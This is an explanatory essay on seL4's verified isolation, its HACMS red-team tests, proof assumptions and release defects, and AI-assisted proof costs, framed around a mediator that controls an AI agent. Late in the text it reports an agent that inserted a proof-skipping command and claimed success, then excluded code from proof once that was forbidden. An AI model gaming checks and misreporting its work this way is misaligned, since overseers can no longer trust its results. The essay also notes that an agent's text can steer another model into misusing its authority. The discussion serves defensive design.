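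The access-control graph determines where information may flow. Partition P may send information to partition Q if P can affect anything that Q can read or that the kernel reveals to Q in response to a call. The theorem uses sources(n, s, Q), the set of partitions that may pass information to Q, directly or through others, during the next n steps from state s.

> Confidentiality means that if states s and t agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition in sources(n, s, Q), then the states reached after n steps from each look the same to Q.

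For instance, s and t might differ only in a card number that belongs to Payments. If Payments is not among the sources for the agent, the agent's memory and registers change in the same way whichever number is there, so nothing the agent does can reveal the number.

The theorem also rules out the allocator that encodes a secret in its choice of slot. To prove the theorem, the team had to remove from the abstract specification every open choice whose result a user program could see, because code could base such a choice on secret data.

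In the refund example, Payments is among the agent's sources. An ordinary endpoint carries information both ways, since a sender can tell when the receiver is ready. Information can therefore flow from Payments to the mediator and on to the agent. The theorem does not restrict what the mediator passes on, so the mediator has to filter it. The designer could replace Orders with a one-way notification and a page that only the mediator can write. Payments would then be unable to send information to the mediator, so the agent could learn nothing about card numbers, but the mediator could not find out whether a payment had succeeded.

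Confidentiality needs a stricter configuration than integrity:

- The graph must be well-formed for every program.
- Only the kernel's timer may cause interrupts. Device drivers have to keep checking their devices instead.
- Channels between partitions must be permanent. At start-up, the system places a spare copy of every capability that crosses a boundary in a container that no program can access. No program can then delete the last copy, which closes the leak through deletion.
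- Partitions must take turns on a fixed schedule, so that one cannot send signals by affecting when another runs.

Because of the last requirement, the seL4 Foundation specifies that confidentiality holds between the domains of seL4's scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. Until recently, developers had to compile a single fixed schedule into the kernel. In June 2026, Proofcraft announced a verified way to load schedules while the system runs. A system can now give each domain long turns while its virtual machines start up and shorter turns afterward.

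On 21 August 2026, Proofcraft announced that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm (AArch64), having proved functional correctness there in 2024 and integrity in 2025. The theorem on AArch64 therefore covers the kernel's C code, subject to the usual assumptions. A proof of correct system set-up for AArch64 is still in progress, so developers must show by other means that their system starts in the configuration the theorem requires.

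### Programs without a specification

Neither theorem takes the code of a user program as an input, and nor do the refinement proofs. Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012) make this explicit in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, which models the device with two networks. The model lists the steps of the trusted router manager: wait for a command, delete the router, create a new one, and so on. The description of an untrusted program has a single entry, AnyOp, which stands for any legal kernel operation, so Linux, with its millions of lines of code, has the same description as a ten-line program.

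The case for seL4 as a precedent rests on the fact that its proof needs no specification of the programs running on the kernel. The Linux router had no specification because it didn't need one, while nobody knows how to write one for a language model. This difference doesn't affect the proof, which covers every sequence of kernel calls. The proof also holds for a more capable program, which may choose its calls more cleverly but has the same set available.

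seL4 carries out each kernel operation itself, and its specification describes what the operation does to memory and kernel objects. A mediator, however, usually passes an approved tool call to another program, such as a shell or a payment service, whose behaviour the mediator's specification does not cover. The integrity theorem can guarantee that the agent did not write to the payment program's memory, but not that the customer was entitled to the refund the agent requested.

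Integrity also does not limit what a permitted message contains, so the agent may put any text into a request. This is harmless if the mediator only compares a number with a limit. But if the receiver is another language model, the text may cause it to use its own authority on the agent's behalf, and the graph allows every change it then makes.

The confidentiality theorem does assume that each user program is a deterministic function of the registers and memory it can read. Any program that runs entirely inside its partition can meet this assumption, including a language model that draws its random numbers from a seed in memory. Murray and colleagues also require a configuration in which partitions cannot communicate through external devices. Many agents send their text to a model on a remote server instead of running one inside their partition. Two agents in separate partitions might be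 able to exchange information through a shared server, which seL4 does not control.

### The HACMS helicopter

Between 2013 and 2017, professional attackers tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, hired them as the Red Team for its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. One computer flies it, and a second, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team broke into the original software within an hour and could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

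*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first put all the existing software in one Linux virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. Next they split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. Finally they rewrote the critical parts, including communication and encryption, as separate programs in a memory-safe language. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, and the engineers assumed that attackers could take it over. It had no access to the flight computer, but it could send data to the mission manager, a program that checked whatever it received.

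The Red Team had the design documents, the source code and the compiled programs. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team attacked the rebuilt helicopter for six weeks without success. DARPA then gave the team full administrator rights on the camera's virtual machine to simulate a successful break-in. The team could not escape the virtual machine or disrupt the rest of the system.

The team repeated the test in flight with pilots on board. One attack came from a USB device carrying a virus, and another from camera software that tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. In its final report, the Red Team wrote that it had found no "security isolation compromises" in the formally verified components.

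DARPA's account adds that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera's partition. This overstates what anyone had proved. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that, in 2018, the configuration of seL4 that supports virtual machines had only a proof of functional correctness; the integrity and confidentiality proofs applied to a different configuration. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the safety of the whole helicopter was also informal. As Anderson observed in 1972, a failed attack leaves the security of a system unknown. Still, these attackers had far better access than most, and the same team had easily defeated the original software.

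The programme also left some attacks out of scope. An attacker could jam the radio link, and the helicopter would obey any command from an authorised user, even one to crash. An agent's mediator has a similar gap if its policy permits a harmful action.

Later tests have had similar results. In August 2021, DARPA took another of the programme's test aircraft, a small quadcopter, to the DEF CON hacker convention, and Gernot Heiser (2021) announced that nobody there had broken in. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run unmodified software for autonomous missions in a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulated surveillance flight with several aircraft. The simulation tested whether the software would work in the virtual machine, and involved no attackers.

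### Timing channels

The confidentiality theorem compares the contents of memory and registers, but its model has no precise measure of time. A program that can time its own operations may therefore learn things the theorem does not cover.

The best-known source of such leaks is the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose program S reads some data, which puts a copy in the cache, and then program T runs. If T uses memory that occupies the same part of the cache, it pushes out S's copy. S's next read of that data is then slow, and S can infer from the delay which part of memory T used. Two cooperating programs can send each other messages this way without any permitted channel.

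Murray and colleagues knew of another timing channel in seL4 itself. The kernel runs mostly with interrupts disabled, so a partition that makes a system call just before its turn ends can delay the start of the next partition's turn. They left timing channels to other methods and argued that nobody can fully eliminate them on ordinary modern hardware.

Researchers at UNSW Sydney have since developed time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms meant to close these channels. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how it works. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the large outer cache. When it switches partitions, it resets the small caches and other hidden state inside the processor core, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the reset leaks no information. The group has implemented this for Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors,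 with added hardware support on RISC-V.

The proof is not finished. The researchers defined time protection formally in 2023. In July 2026 they were still proving a central invariant on seL4's abstract specification, that references to kernel objects never lead outside a fixed set. They were also still extending the refinement proof to cover the C code. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with time protection*, Sison reported that a new approach had removed the main reason this work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs.

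Communication between partitions makes the problem harder. If partition S may send data to partition T through a shared page, but T must not send anything back, T's reads can still push S's data out of the cache, and S can measure the delay. Copying the data between separate pages avoids this but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. The group is now working with an experimental RISC-V processor whose cache lets the kernel clear one partition's share at a time.

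A mediator and an agent have to communicate, so they would need this kind of protected channel as well as basic time protection. Until both mechanisms have proofs, seL4's confidentiality theorem does not show that a mediator can keep a secret from an agent that runs code on the same processor and can measure time.

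## What the proofs assume and the defects found outside them

seL4's proofs leave out or take for granted several features of a real machine, including timing. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, because a fault can still occur wherever one is false. Checking the list takes far less work than checking ten thousand lines of code by hand, but since 2024 developers have fixed several serious defects in the places it names.

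### The published assumptions

The most basic assumption is that the hardware works. The processor and memory must behave as the formal model predicts, be free from tampering, and stay within their operating conditions. If a cosmic ray changed one bit of a stored capability, the capability might refer to a different object, and the kernel would give its holder access to it. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes that memory keeps its contents.

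The Arm version of the kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code, and the other versions have a similar amount. The proofs assume that this code is correct. It runs mainly when a program enters or leaves the kernel, and when the kernel operates the hardware directly. If the exit code restored one register wrongly, a program could resume with a value that belonged to another program, even if all the C code were correct.

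The proofs also assume that the kernel's operations for managing caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) are correct, and that these operations don't affect how the kernel itself behaves. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones, and the TLB stores recent translations. When the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program, it must also remove the stored translation, or the program could keep writing to the page after it has been reassigned. Caches cause a similar problem, because main memory may still hold old data after the cached copy has changed.

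Boot code accounts for about 1,200 lines, which run once to bring the kernel into a consistent initial state. Forward simulation needs the relation between specification and code to hold at the start, and the boot code is supposed to make it hold. If it left two kernel objects overlapping in memory, the induction would have no valid first step and the later guarantees would not follow. (The system set-up proof for 32-bit Arm concerns a later stage, when a user program hands out the capabilities.)

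The kernel also uses virtual addresses for its own memory, and this part of the proof relies partly on human judgement. The proof's model assumes that memory is well-behaved while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the team listed the conditions the kernel must meet and proved that it meets them, but Isabelle cannot check that the list is complete. If a condition is missing, the kernel might change an address translation it was relying on, and its next write would go to a different memory location from the one the proof assumes.

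The proofs assume that devices with direct memory access (DMA), which read and write memory without going through the processor, are absent or do not misbehave. A faulty driver could tell a network card to store an incoming packet on top of the kernel, and nothing in the kernel's code could prevent it. The seL4 Foundation therefore states that drivers for these devices need their own verification for the proof to apply. Most large models run on graphics processors, which also use DMA. If a model and its mediator shared a machine, the graphics driver would also have to be trusted, unless other hardware restricted which memory the device could reach.

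The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, which the seL4 Foundation says is false. Meltdown, a processor flaw that became public in 2018, let a program work out the contents of kernel memory from traces left in the cache. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added an optional defence for 64-bit x86 that keeps most of the kernel out of the address space that user programs run in.

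Developers do not have to trust the compiler on processors that the machine-code proof supports, provided they use the right settings. Elsewhere, a compiler error could still break a property that the C proof established. For example, GCC 14.2 mistranslated a function on RISC-V in the library through which programs call the kernel, and release 16.0.0 includes a fix.

Finally, everyone who relies on the theorems assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly. If either assumption were false, a theorem that Isabelle accepted might be false. The Foundation considers this very unlikely. Isabelle's trusted core is small, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The solvers that compare the C code with the machine code provide less assurance than Isabelle.

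Researchers could in theory remove all the assumptions about the kernel's own code. At least two other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification. The difficulty is combining such results in one framework. Some assumptions about the physical world would remain in any case.

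### Four explanations for a failure

Suppose a customer receives two refunds for one order, although someone has proved that the refund gateway allows only one. There are four possible explanations:

1. The theorem is wrong. The proof assistant accepted a faulty proof, and the code breaks its specification even though every assumption holds.
2. An assumption is false. The proof took for granted that the database keeps every record, and the database lost one.
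3. The configuration is unverified. The operator switched on a parallel mode that the proof does not cover.
4. The specification permits something unwanted. It allows one refund per order number, and the shop gives a replacement order a new number.

The customer gets the same extra money in each case, but the repairs differ. A wrong theorem would cast doubt on everything else the same proof assistant had accepted. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the machine until someone repairs the component it relied on. A defect in an unverified configuration needs an ordinary bug fix, and perhaps a proof later. If the specification permits the harm, someone has to change the specification and then prove the code against the new version.

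seL4's leak through deletion is an example of an unwanted specification, and no wrong theorem has come to light in testing or use. The other two explanations cover most of the defects in recent releases.

June Andronick, who runs Proofcraft, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that inappropriate claims about seL4's verification could have serious consequences in real systems. An engineer who hears only that seL4 is verified may pick an unverified configuration or connect a device that breaks one of the proof's assumptions.

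### Release 16.0.0

The release of 22 July 2026 fixed three defects that the seL4 Foundation classed as security-relevant. Two of them affected verified configurations.

One defect was a crash on 32-bit Arm processors with hypervisor mode switched off. A program could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised a fault while the kernel was running, and the whole system stopped. The defect was present in every earlier release and affected the configuration with the most complete set of proofs.

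Functional correctness is supposed to rule out crashes, but this one was possible because the proof assumes that cache maintenance does not affect the kernel's behaviour. That is true only if the kernel uses the operation correctly, on mapped memory. The assumption left out this condition, so the proof never required the kernel to check it. The assembly code and the processor may both have worked as intended, but the rest of the kernel used them incorrectly, and an assumption about "the hardware layer" can easily hide that kind of mistake.

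Few programs could have caused the crash. Systems built with seL4's standard frameworks, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give their components the necessary capabilities. However, dynamic systems commonly have a component that creates kernel objects for others, and it could have obtained those capabilities.

The other defect in verified configurations involved a register that holds the result of an address translation requested by a guest operating system on Arm processors in hypervisor mode. When the kernel switched between guests, it did not keep their values of this register separate, so one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The Foundation rated the severity as medium, and the defect did not affect ordinary programs. The proofs assume that this part of context switching is correct. Proofcraft completed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2025, and the defect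 remained in that configuration for over a year afterward.

The third defect was far more dangerous because it let an attacker on 64-bit x86 processors escape from a virtual machine and run their own code in kernel mode. The attacker needed control of both the guest and the virtual machine monitor, the user program that manages it. The defect affected only builds of releases 13.0.0 to 15.0.0 that support 64-bit guests, and none of these builds had a proof. Release 13.0.0 introduced that support in July 2024, so the defect seems to have arrived with it and remained for two years.

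Of the three defects, the x86 one matters most to an operator who runs agents in Linux virtual machines on x86 servers. The two defects in verified configurations could stop the system or corrupt one register. A crash would also stop the mediator, so a refund gateway would issue no refunds until someone restarted it. An attacker with control of the kernel could skip the gateway's check.

### Releases 13.0.0 and 14.0.0

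The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists three security-relevant fixes. A null pointer could crash the kernel on Arm systems that combined several cores with hypervisor mode. Proofs of functional correctness exclude this kind of error. People generally assumed that combination worked, but it had not been verified or thoroughly tested. Cache maintenance could also crash the kernel on 64-bit Arm with hypervisor mode off, another unverified configuration. The third defect affected Arm processors more widely. When the kernel cleared a page of memory, the zeros could remain in the cache, and a program that read main memory directly would still see the old contents. The risk of a leak between security domains was low, because systems with such domains already avoid reusing memory across them.

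The crash on 64-bit Arm resembles the one that developers fixed on 32-bit Arm two years later. In both, the kernel performed cache maintenance on a page in an unsuitable state. The 2024 notes were correct that the first defect did not affect 32-bit Arm, but a closely related defect did, and it was still in the verified kernel. Cache handling gets thorough manual review, and the seL4 Foundation describes its tests for assumed code of this kind as fairly dense, but neither caught the missing check.

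The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) has one security-relevant entry, a crash on x86 systems with hardware support for virtual machines. The kernel had kept faulty records of virtual processors since release 4.0.0. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, reported and fixed the defect.

The same release notes list a less serious defect, but do not make clear whether it was in the proved code. In some circumstances, when a virtual machine monitor changed a virtual processor's timer registers, the kernel restored the old values. Alison Felizzi and Ryan Barry found this independently while the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in hypervisor mode was under way. Proofcraft had already proved functional correctness for that architecture. If the fault was in the proved code, the specification must have allowed the unwanted behaviour. The fault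 may instead have been in register operations whose behaviour the proof assumes, as with the register defect of 2026.

The checks on a call that sets a program's scheduling parameters had been more lenient than the reference manual, and the same release tightened them. If a verified configuration had those lenient checks, its specification must have allowed them too, or the refinement proof would have failed. The proof connects code to a specification in Isabelle, so people still have to compare that specification with the manual.

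| Release | Defect | Consequence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Null pointer, multicore Arm in hypervisor mode | Crash | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 | Cache maintenance, 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | Crash | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not written through to RAM, Arm | Old data stays readable | False assumption |
| 14.0.0 | Faulty records of virtual processors, x86 | Crash | Unverified configuration |
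| 14.0.0 | Timer registers restored to old values, Arm | Lost changes | False assumption or unwanted specification |
| 16.0.0 | Missing check before cache maintenance, 32-bit Arm | Crash | False assumption |
| 16.0.0 | Register shared between guests, Arm in hypervisor mode | One guest can alter another's value | False assumption |
| 16.0.0 | Escape from a virtual machine, 64-bit x86 | Attacker's code runs in the kernel | Unverified configuration |

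### The 2026 audit and release 17.0.0

In autumn 2026, developers looked for defects of these kinds. According to the seL4 Foundation, release 17.0.0 concentrated on fixing problems in unverified configurations and auditing the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation thanked Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, for reporting "a number of these issues" in a constructive and useful way. The release contains security-relevant changes, and the Foundation recommends that everyone upgrade. At the start of December, it was still the Foundation's newest announced release.

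By this description, the defects involved either unverified configurations or false assumptions. The announcement does not give the number of each kind, identify which issues came from Anthropic, or describe the methods Anthropic used. It mentions no wrong theorem and no fault in the specification. That is weak evidence that there were none, because the audit was directed at code outside the proofs, and finding unwanted behaviour in the specification would have required reading it.

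The audit shows a benefit of listing assumptions. In verified configurations, the auditors could leave out most of the C code and spend their time on a few thousand lines whose limits were already known. They could not have narrowed their search this way in an ordinary kernel, where any line might contain a serious flaw.

### Defect counts and search effort

All seven of the security-relevant defects in releases 13.0.0, 14.0.0 and 16.0.0 were outside what the proofs cover. In the verified configurations, assembly and boot code make up a small part of the kernel, so this would be surprising if defects were spread evenly through the code. The proofs are one explanation, since the work on them exposed many bugs in the C code. But code that manages caches and registers is also hard to write and test, and would probably have had more defects for its size anyway. Unverified configurations often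 contain newer features that fewer people have used. The release notes don't contain enough information to separate these effects.

Small size alone does not explain seL4's record. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built on microkernels.

The number of known defects also depends on how hard people have looked. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel in a single scan. The agents built a working exploit for each, and every one let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The scan cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. Linux contained those flaws before the scan, so the earlier count of known vulnerabilities was a poor guide to how many there were.

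The same caution applies to the parts of seL4 without a proof. One release had three security-relevant fixes and the next had one, but these counts may reflect who was searching at the time, and release notes do not record how many hours anyone spent on each part of the kernel. For the proved code, the case for correctness depends on the proof and on whether its assumptions hold, rather than on failed searches for defects.

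The notes also can't be used to estimate how many defects remain. A common way to make such an estimate is to have two teams search the same code independently. The more their findings overlap, the fewer defects probably remain. For these three releases, the notes list two independent finders for only one defect, the timer fault in 14.0.0, which is far too little for an estimate. A better test would be for a second team to repeat the 2026 audit without seeing the first team's results.

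## What the seL4 proof cost and what such proofs cost with AI

The 2009 proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. Few companies would put that much work into a refund gateway, so a verified mediator is practical only if such proofs now take less work. AI agents now write machine-checked proofs of whole programs with little human help. The reported savings in human time range from about fourfold to 350-fold, and the smaller figures are better estimates for a new mediator.

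### Effort in 2009

Klein and colleagues break the work down as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Proof tools, language frameworks and libraries | 9 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | Just under 3 |

The kernel itself took little work compared with Pistachio, another kernel in the L4 family, on which a team in Karlsruhe had spent about 6 person-years. The last three rows add up to the 20 person-years of proof work. The Isabelle text, including its frameworks, libraries and generated proofs, came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. If a person-year has 220 working days, each line of C took about half a person-day to verify.

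Later projects can reuse much of the tooling that took 9 person-years to build. Klein and colleagues therefore forecast that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 with design and coding. The 6 person-years come to a little over an hour of proof work per line of code. SLOCCount, a program that predicts development effort from line counts, estimated 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of seL4's size, so the proof would roughly double the total effort.

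Klein and colleagues also compared the proof's cost with that of certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. An industry rule of thumb put certification at EAL6, the second-highest level, at $10,000 per line of code, which would be $87 million for seL4. The proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line, assuming $200,000 per person-year. The comparison is inexact because certification includes an outside evaluation, but the estimate for certification is about twenty times the cost of the proof, and EAL6 does not require a proof about the code.

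### The cost of changing verified code

The team had changed the kernel several times during the project, so the 2009 paper could report how much work it took to repair the proof after such changes.

| Change | Extent | Time to build | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations with the same visible behaviour | Small | Not given | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines a few existing ones | Small | 1 day | Under 1 person-week |
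| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | Not given | About 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities show why the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. A reply capability is a single-use token that lets a program answer whoever sent it a message. The kernel creates one when the message arrives and deletes it right after use. Before reply capabilities, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. Some of those conditions didn't hold in the new code, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the entire kernel, which took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

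The MCS configuration, which lets a designer limit each program's processor time, is the largest feature added since. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) describes the functional-correctness proof of MCS for RISC-V as "years in the making" but gives no figure in person-years. Until June 2026, anyone who needed the feature had to run an unverified kernel.

Changes to a mediator would vary in the same way in how much proof work they need. If the theorem holds for every possible refund limit, an operator can raise the limit without a new proof. A rule for a new tool with its own records would resemble the system call that took under a week. Letting one agent hand part of its authority to another could be as disruptive as reply capabilities, because all the existing rules would have been written on the assumption that authority does not move between agents.

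Verification also removes one kind of maintenance. Once the proof is complete, developers no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

### AI proofs of existing seL4 theorems

Researchers have used seL4 to test AI systems by deleting the human-written proof of a theorem and asking the system for a new one, which Isabelle then checks. In an early test of this kind, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected theorems.

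*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The researchers trained it on about 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what the step does. Given up to 256 attempts at each of 660 theorems, the model proved 341, or 51.67%. With five attempts per theorem, it proved 37%. It did worst on the theorems about refinement to C, which are closest to the code, proving 13 of 46.

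A proof engineer has a harder task than the model had. The model's successful proofs were short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. For each theorem, the model also received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, and finding these is a large part of the work. In a comparison on 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds each proof one step at a time. After every step, Isabelle displays what is left to prove, and a small model proposes 128 next steps. Other software repairs steps that fail, for instance by replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with a similar one that exists. Counterexample finders discard branches in which the remaining goal is false. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer,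 Isabelle's standard link to automatic provers, tries to finish the most promising branches.

This system proved 77.6% of the theorems in its test sets, which came from the FVEL benchmark of seL4 theorems. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. But these percentages count a two-line proof the same as a fifty-line one. The theorems the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and it proved around 20% of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save 79.8% of expert effort if people wrote the opening lines of the harder proofs, but that average also counts every theorem equally. If effort in 2009 had been proportional to proof length, automating 36.2% of it would have left nearly 13 of the 20 person-years.

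Even that may be too generous, because the theorems in these tests came from a finished project. The 2009 team had to find the invariants, and often tried to prove statements that were false because the design or the code was wrong. Proving most of the lemmas also doesn't prove the main theorem, which depends on every lemma in its chain.

The models may also have been trained on the test proofs, since seL4's proofs have been public since 2014. Both groups kept the test proofs out of their own training data, but the models they started from could already have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.55% of their model's proofs differed from the human ones. In He and colleagues' tests, similarity to the human proofs fell as proofs got longer, whereas a model reproducing memorized proofs should have stayed close to the original at any length. This is fairly good evidence against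 copying. However, training on thousands of other seL4 proofs still teaches a model the project's lemmas and conventions. Without that training, the small models that He and colleagues used proved almost nothing, even with the step-by-step search. A new mediator would have no earlier proofs of its own to train on.

### Frontier models and whole systems

Larger models no longer need special training, and the seL4 percentages are out of date as a measure of what AI can prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave complete lemmas to prove to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads the project, writes a proof using any approach, receives the proof assistant's error message and tries again, up to thirty times.

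It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs in the proof assistant Coq. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for parts of the standard library of Rust, a memory-safe language. In another library, it proved all 318 theorems, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. Iris is especially relevant to gateways that handle many agents' calls in parallel. seL4's proof does not help with that parallelism because it covers only sequential execution.

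Iris's proofs are public too, so memory may have helped. The agent also proved 72 lemmas in an unfinished version of Iris for Lean, another proof assistant. Nobody had yet proved these in Lean, so the agent could have remembered only the Coq originals. In all these tests, people had already chosen the statements and arranged them so that each could build on earlier ones.

Agents have since produced entire verified programs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to using AI with the verification language F*, describes a garbage collector for the OCaml language and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, the same order of magnitude as the seL4 proof of 2009. The garbage collector can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0, and the TLS program exchanges data with the widely used OpenSSL. The guide doesn't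 report how many hours people spent on them, but several other projects do report their hours.

In *Proofs Promptly* (2026), Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues used agents to write verified data structures, translate unverified code into a formal language and move existing proofs to new frameworks. Three experts finished the work in two weeks, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that it would have taken roughly half a year by hand. If that means half a year for one person, the agents reduced the labour about fourfold.

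Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore had a similar result with the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references unsafely. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, reports that he wrote 39,000 lines with Claude in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

The figure that looks most widely applicable comes from security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of 77,700 lines in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. AI agents wrote nearly all of it. The automatic prover proved 49,280 separate conditions, called proof obligations. Only 3,496 of these obligations come from the collection's secure messaging client and its TLS code. For most modules, the obligations show only that the program will not overflow, read outside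 an array or use uninitialised data. Some simpler components, such as the AES cipher, also have a proof that they compute the right result.

Philipp estimates that using the agent reduces the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. The factor of 20 includes time for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative.

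The largest saving comes from Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, which translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq (the new name for Coq) to Lean and proved each translation faithful. AI handled 97% of the statements without help. People spent about 15 hours on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest.

| Project | Human time with AI | Time without AI | Saving | Where the specification came from |
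|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 3 people for 2 weeks | About half a year | About 4 times | Agents wrote it and experts reviewed it |
| Sergey's borrow checker | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months | About 4 times | Sergey formalised an existing language feature |
| FrodoKEM in SPARK | About 6 hours | About 6 weeks | 20 to 40 times | Mostly the language's own rules against run-time errors |
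| Theorem Labs | About 2 days | 2.75 person-years | 350 times | A program generated it from the original text |

Apart from the six weeks for FrodoKEM, the times without AI are estimates. The projects also differ in their tasks and models, so the table can't establish why some saved more time than others. Still, the saving was largest where people had the least to decide about what to prove. The people who run a mediator have to decide its policy, so the two fourfold results are the closest comparison. Moving a verified mediator to another programming language would be more like the textbook translation, because the existing program would supply the specification.

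An AI agent also benefits from having an earlier proof to adapt. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 verify one stage of a compiler, and humans wrote none of the new proof code. The agent adapted the proof of a closely related stage, on which human experts had spent several months. Agents could likewise adapt the proof of the first verified mediator for later ones.

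### Specifications and weak checks

Ioannidis and colleagues say the expert still has to explain the problem, review specifications that agents have generated and occasionally supply a key invariant. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, found that people had to do more. Their AI provers handled routine lemmas about cryptographic code, but people had to find the loop invariants and decide what to assume about external interfaces. Their account is based on two complete AI proofs and some informal trials, and the F* programs suggest that newer agents can find many invariants themselves. For a mediator, people will probably still have to decide what to assume about external interfaces, because the payment system or shell it controls is outside the code under proof.

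Reviewing also takes work. seL4's abstract specification had 4,900 lines, and the F* guide warns that agents can produce far more than people can check. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Every proof obligation still passed, because none covered the order of the fields. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A company could not test its own refund policy this way, because the policy has no independent implementation.

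Agents may also try to get around a check. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, it inserted a command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. After new instructions forbade this, agents excluded code from the proof in many places instead. Some exclusions are legitimate, so Philipp relies on written rules and human review to prevent improper exclusions.

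Kan and colleagues' software automatically blocks any edit that adds an unproved axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, and checks that no target lemma has disappeared or changed. These checks work well when people have fixed the theorem statement in advance, but they offer less protection if the agent writes the statement too. Suppose an agent proves that the refund gateway never allows a refund for an order already in its record. A gateway that never writes anything in the record would satisfy this theorem while paying every request. A reviewer would have to notice that the specification does not require the gateway to record each refund.

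### An estimate for a mediator of 1,000 lines

These figures allow a rough estimate for a small mediator, under four assumptions:

- The mediator has 1,000 lines of code and handles one request at a time.
- The proof establishes functional correctness against a written policy.
- Proof effort is proportional to the number of lines, and a person-year has 220 working days.
- The estimate leaves out design and coding, as well as any work on the operating system, compiler or tools.

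A team that already has its proof tools would need 152 to 278 person-days. The rows for AI show that range divided by the factors by which AI reduced the work in the published projects.

| Rate | Proof effort for 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| 2009, including the development of tools | 506 person-days |
| 2009, seL4-specific proof only | 278 person-days |
| 2009 forecast for a new kernel | 152 person-days |
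| With AI, fourfold saving | 38 to 70 person-days |
| With AI, 20-fold saving | 8 to 14 person-days |
| With AI, 40-fold saving | 4 to 7 person-days |

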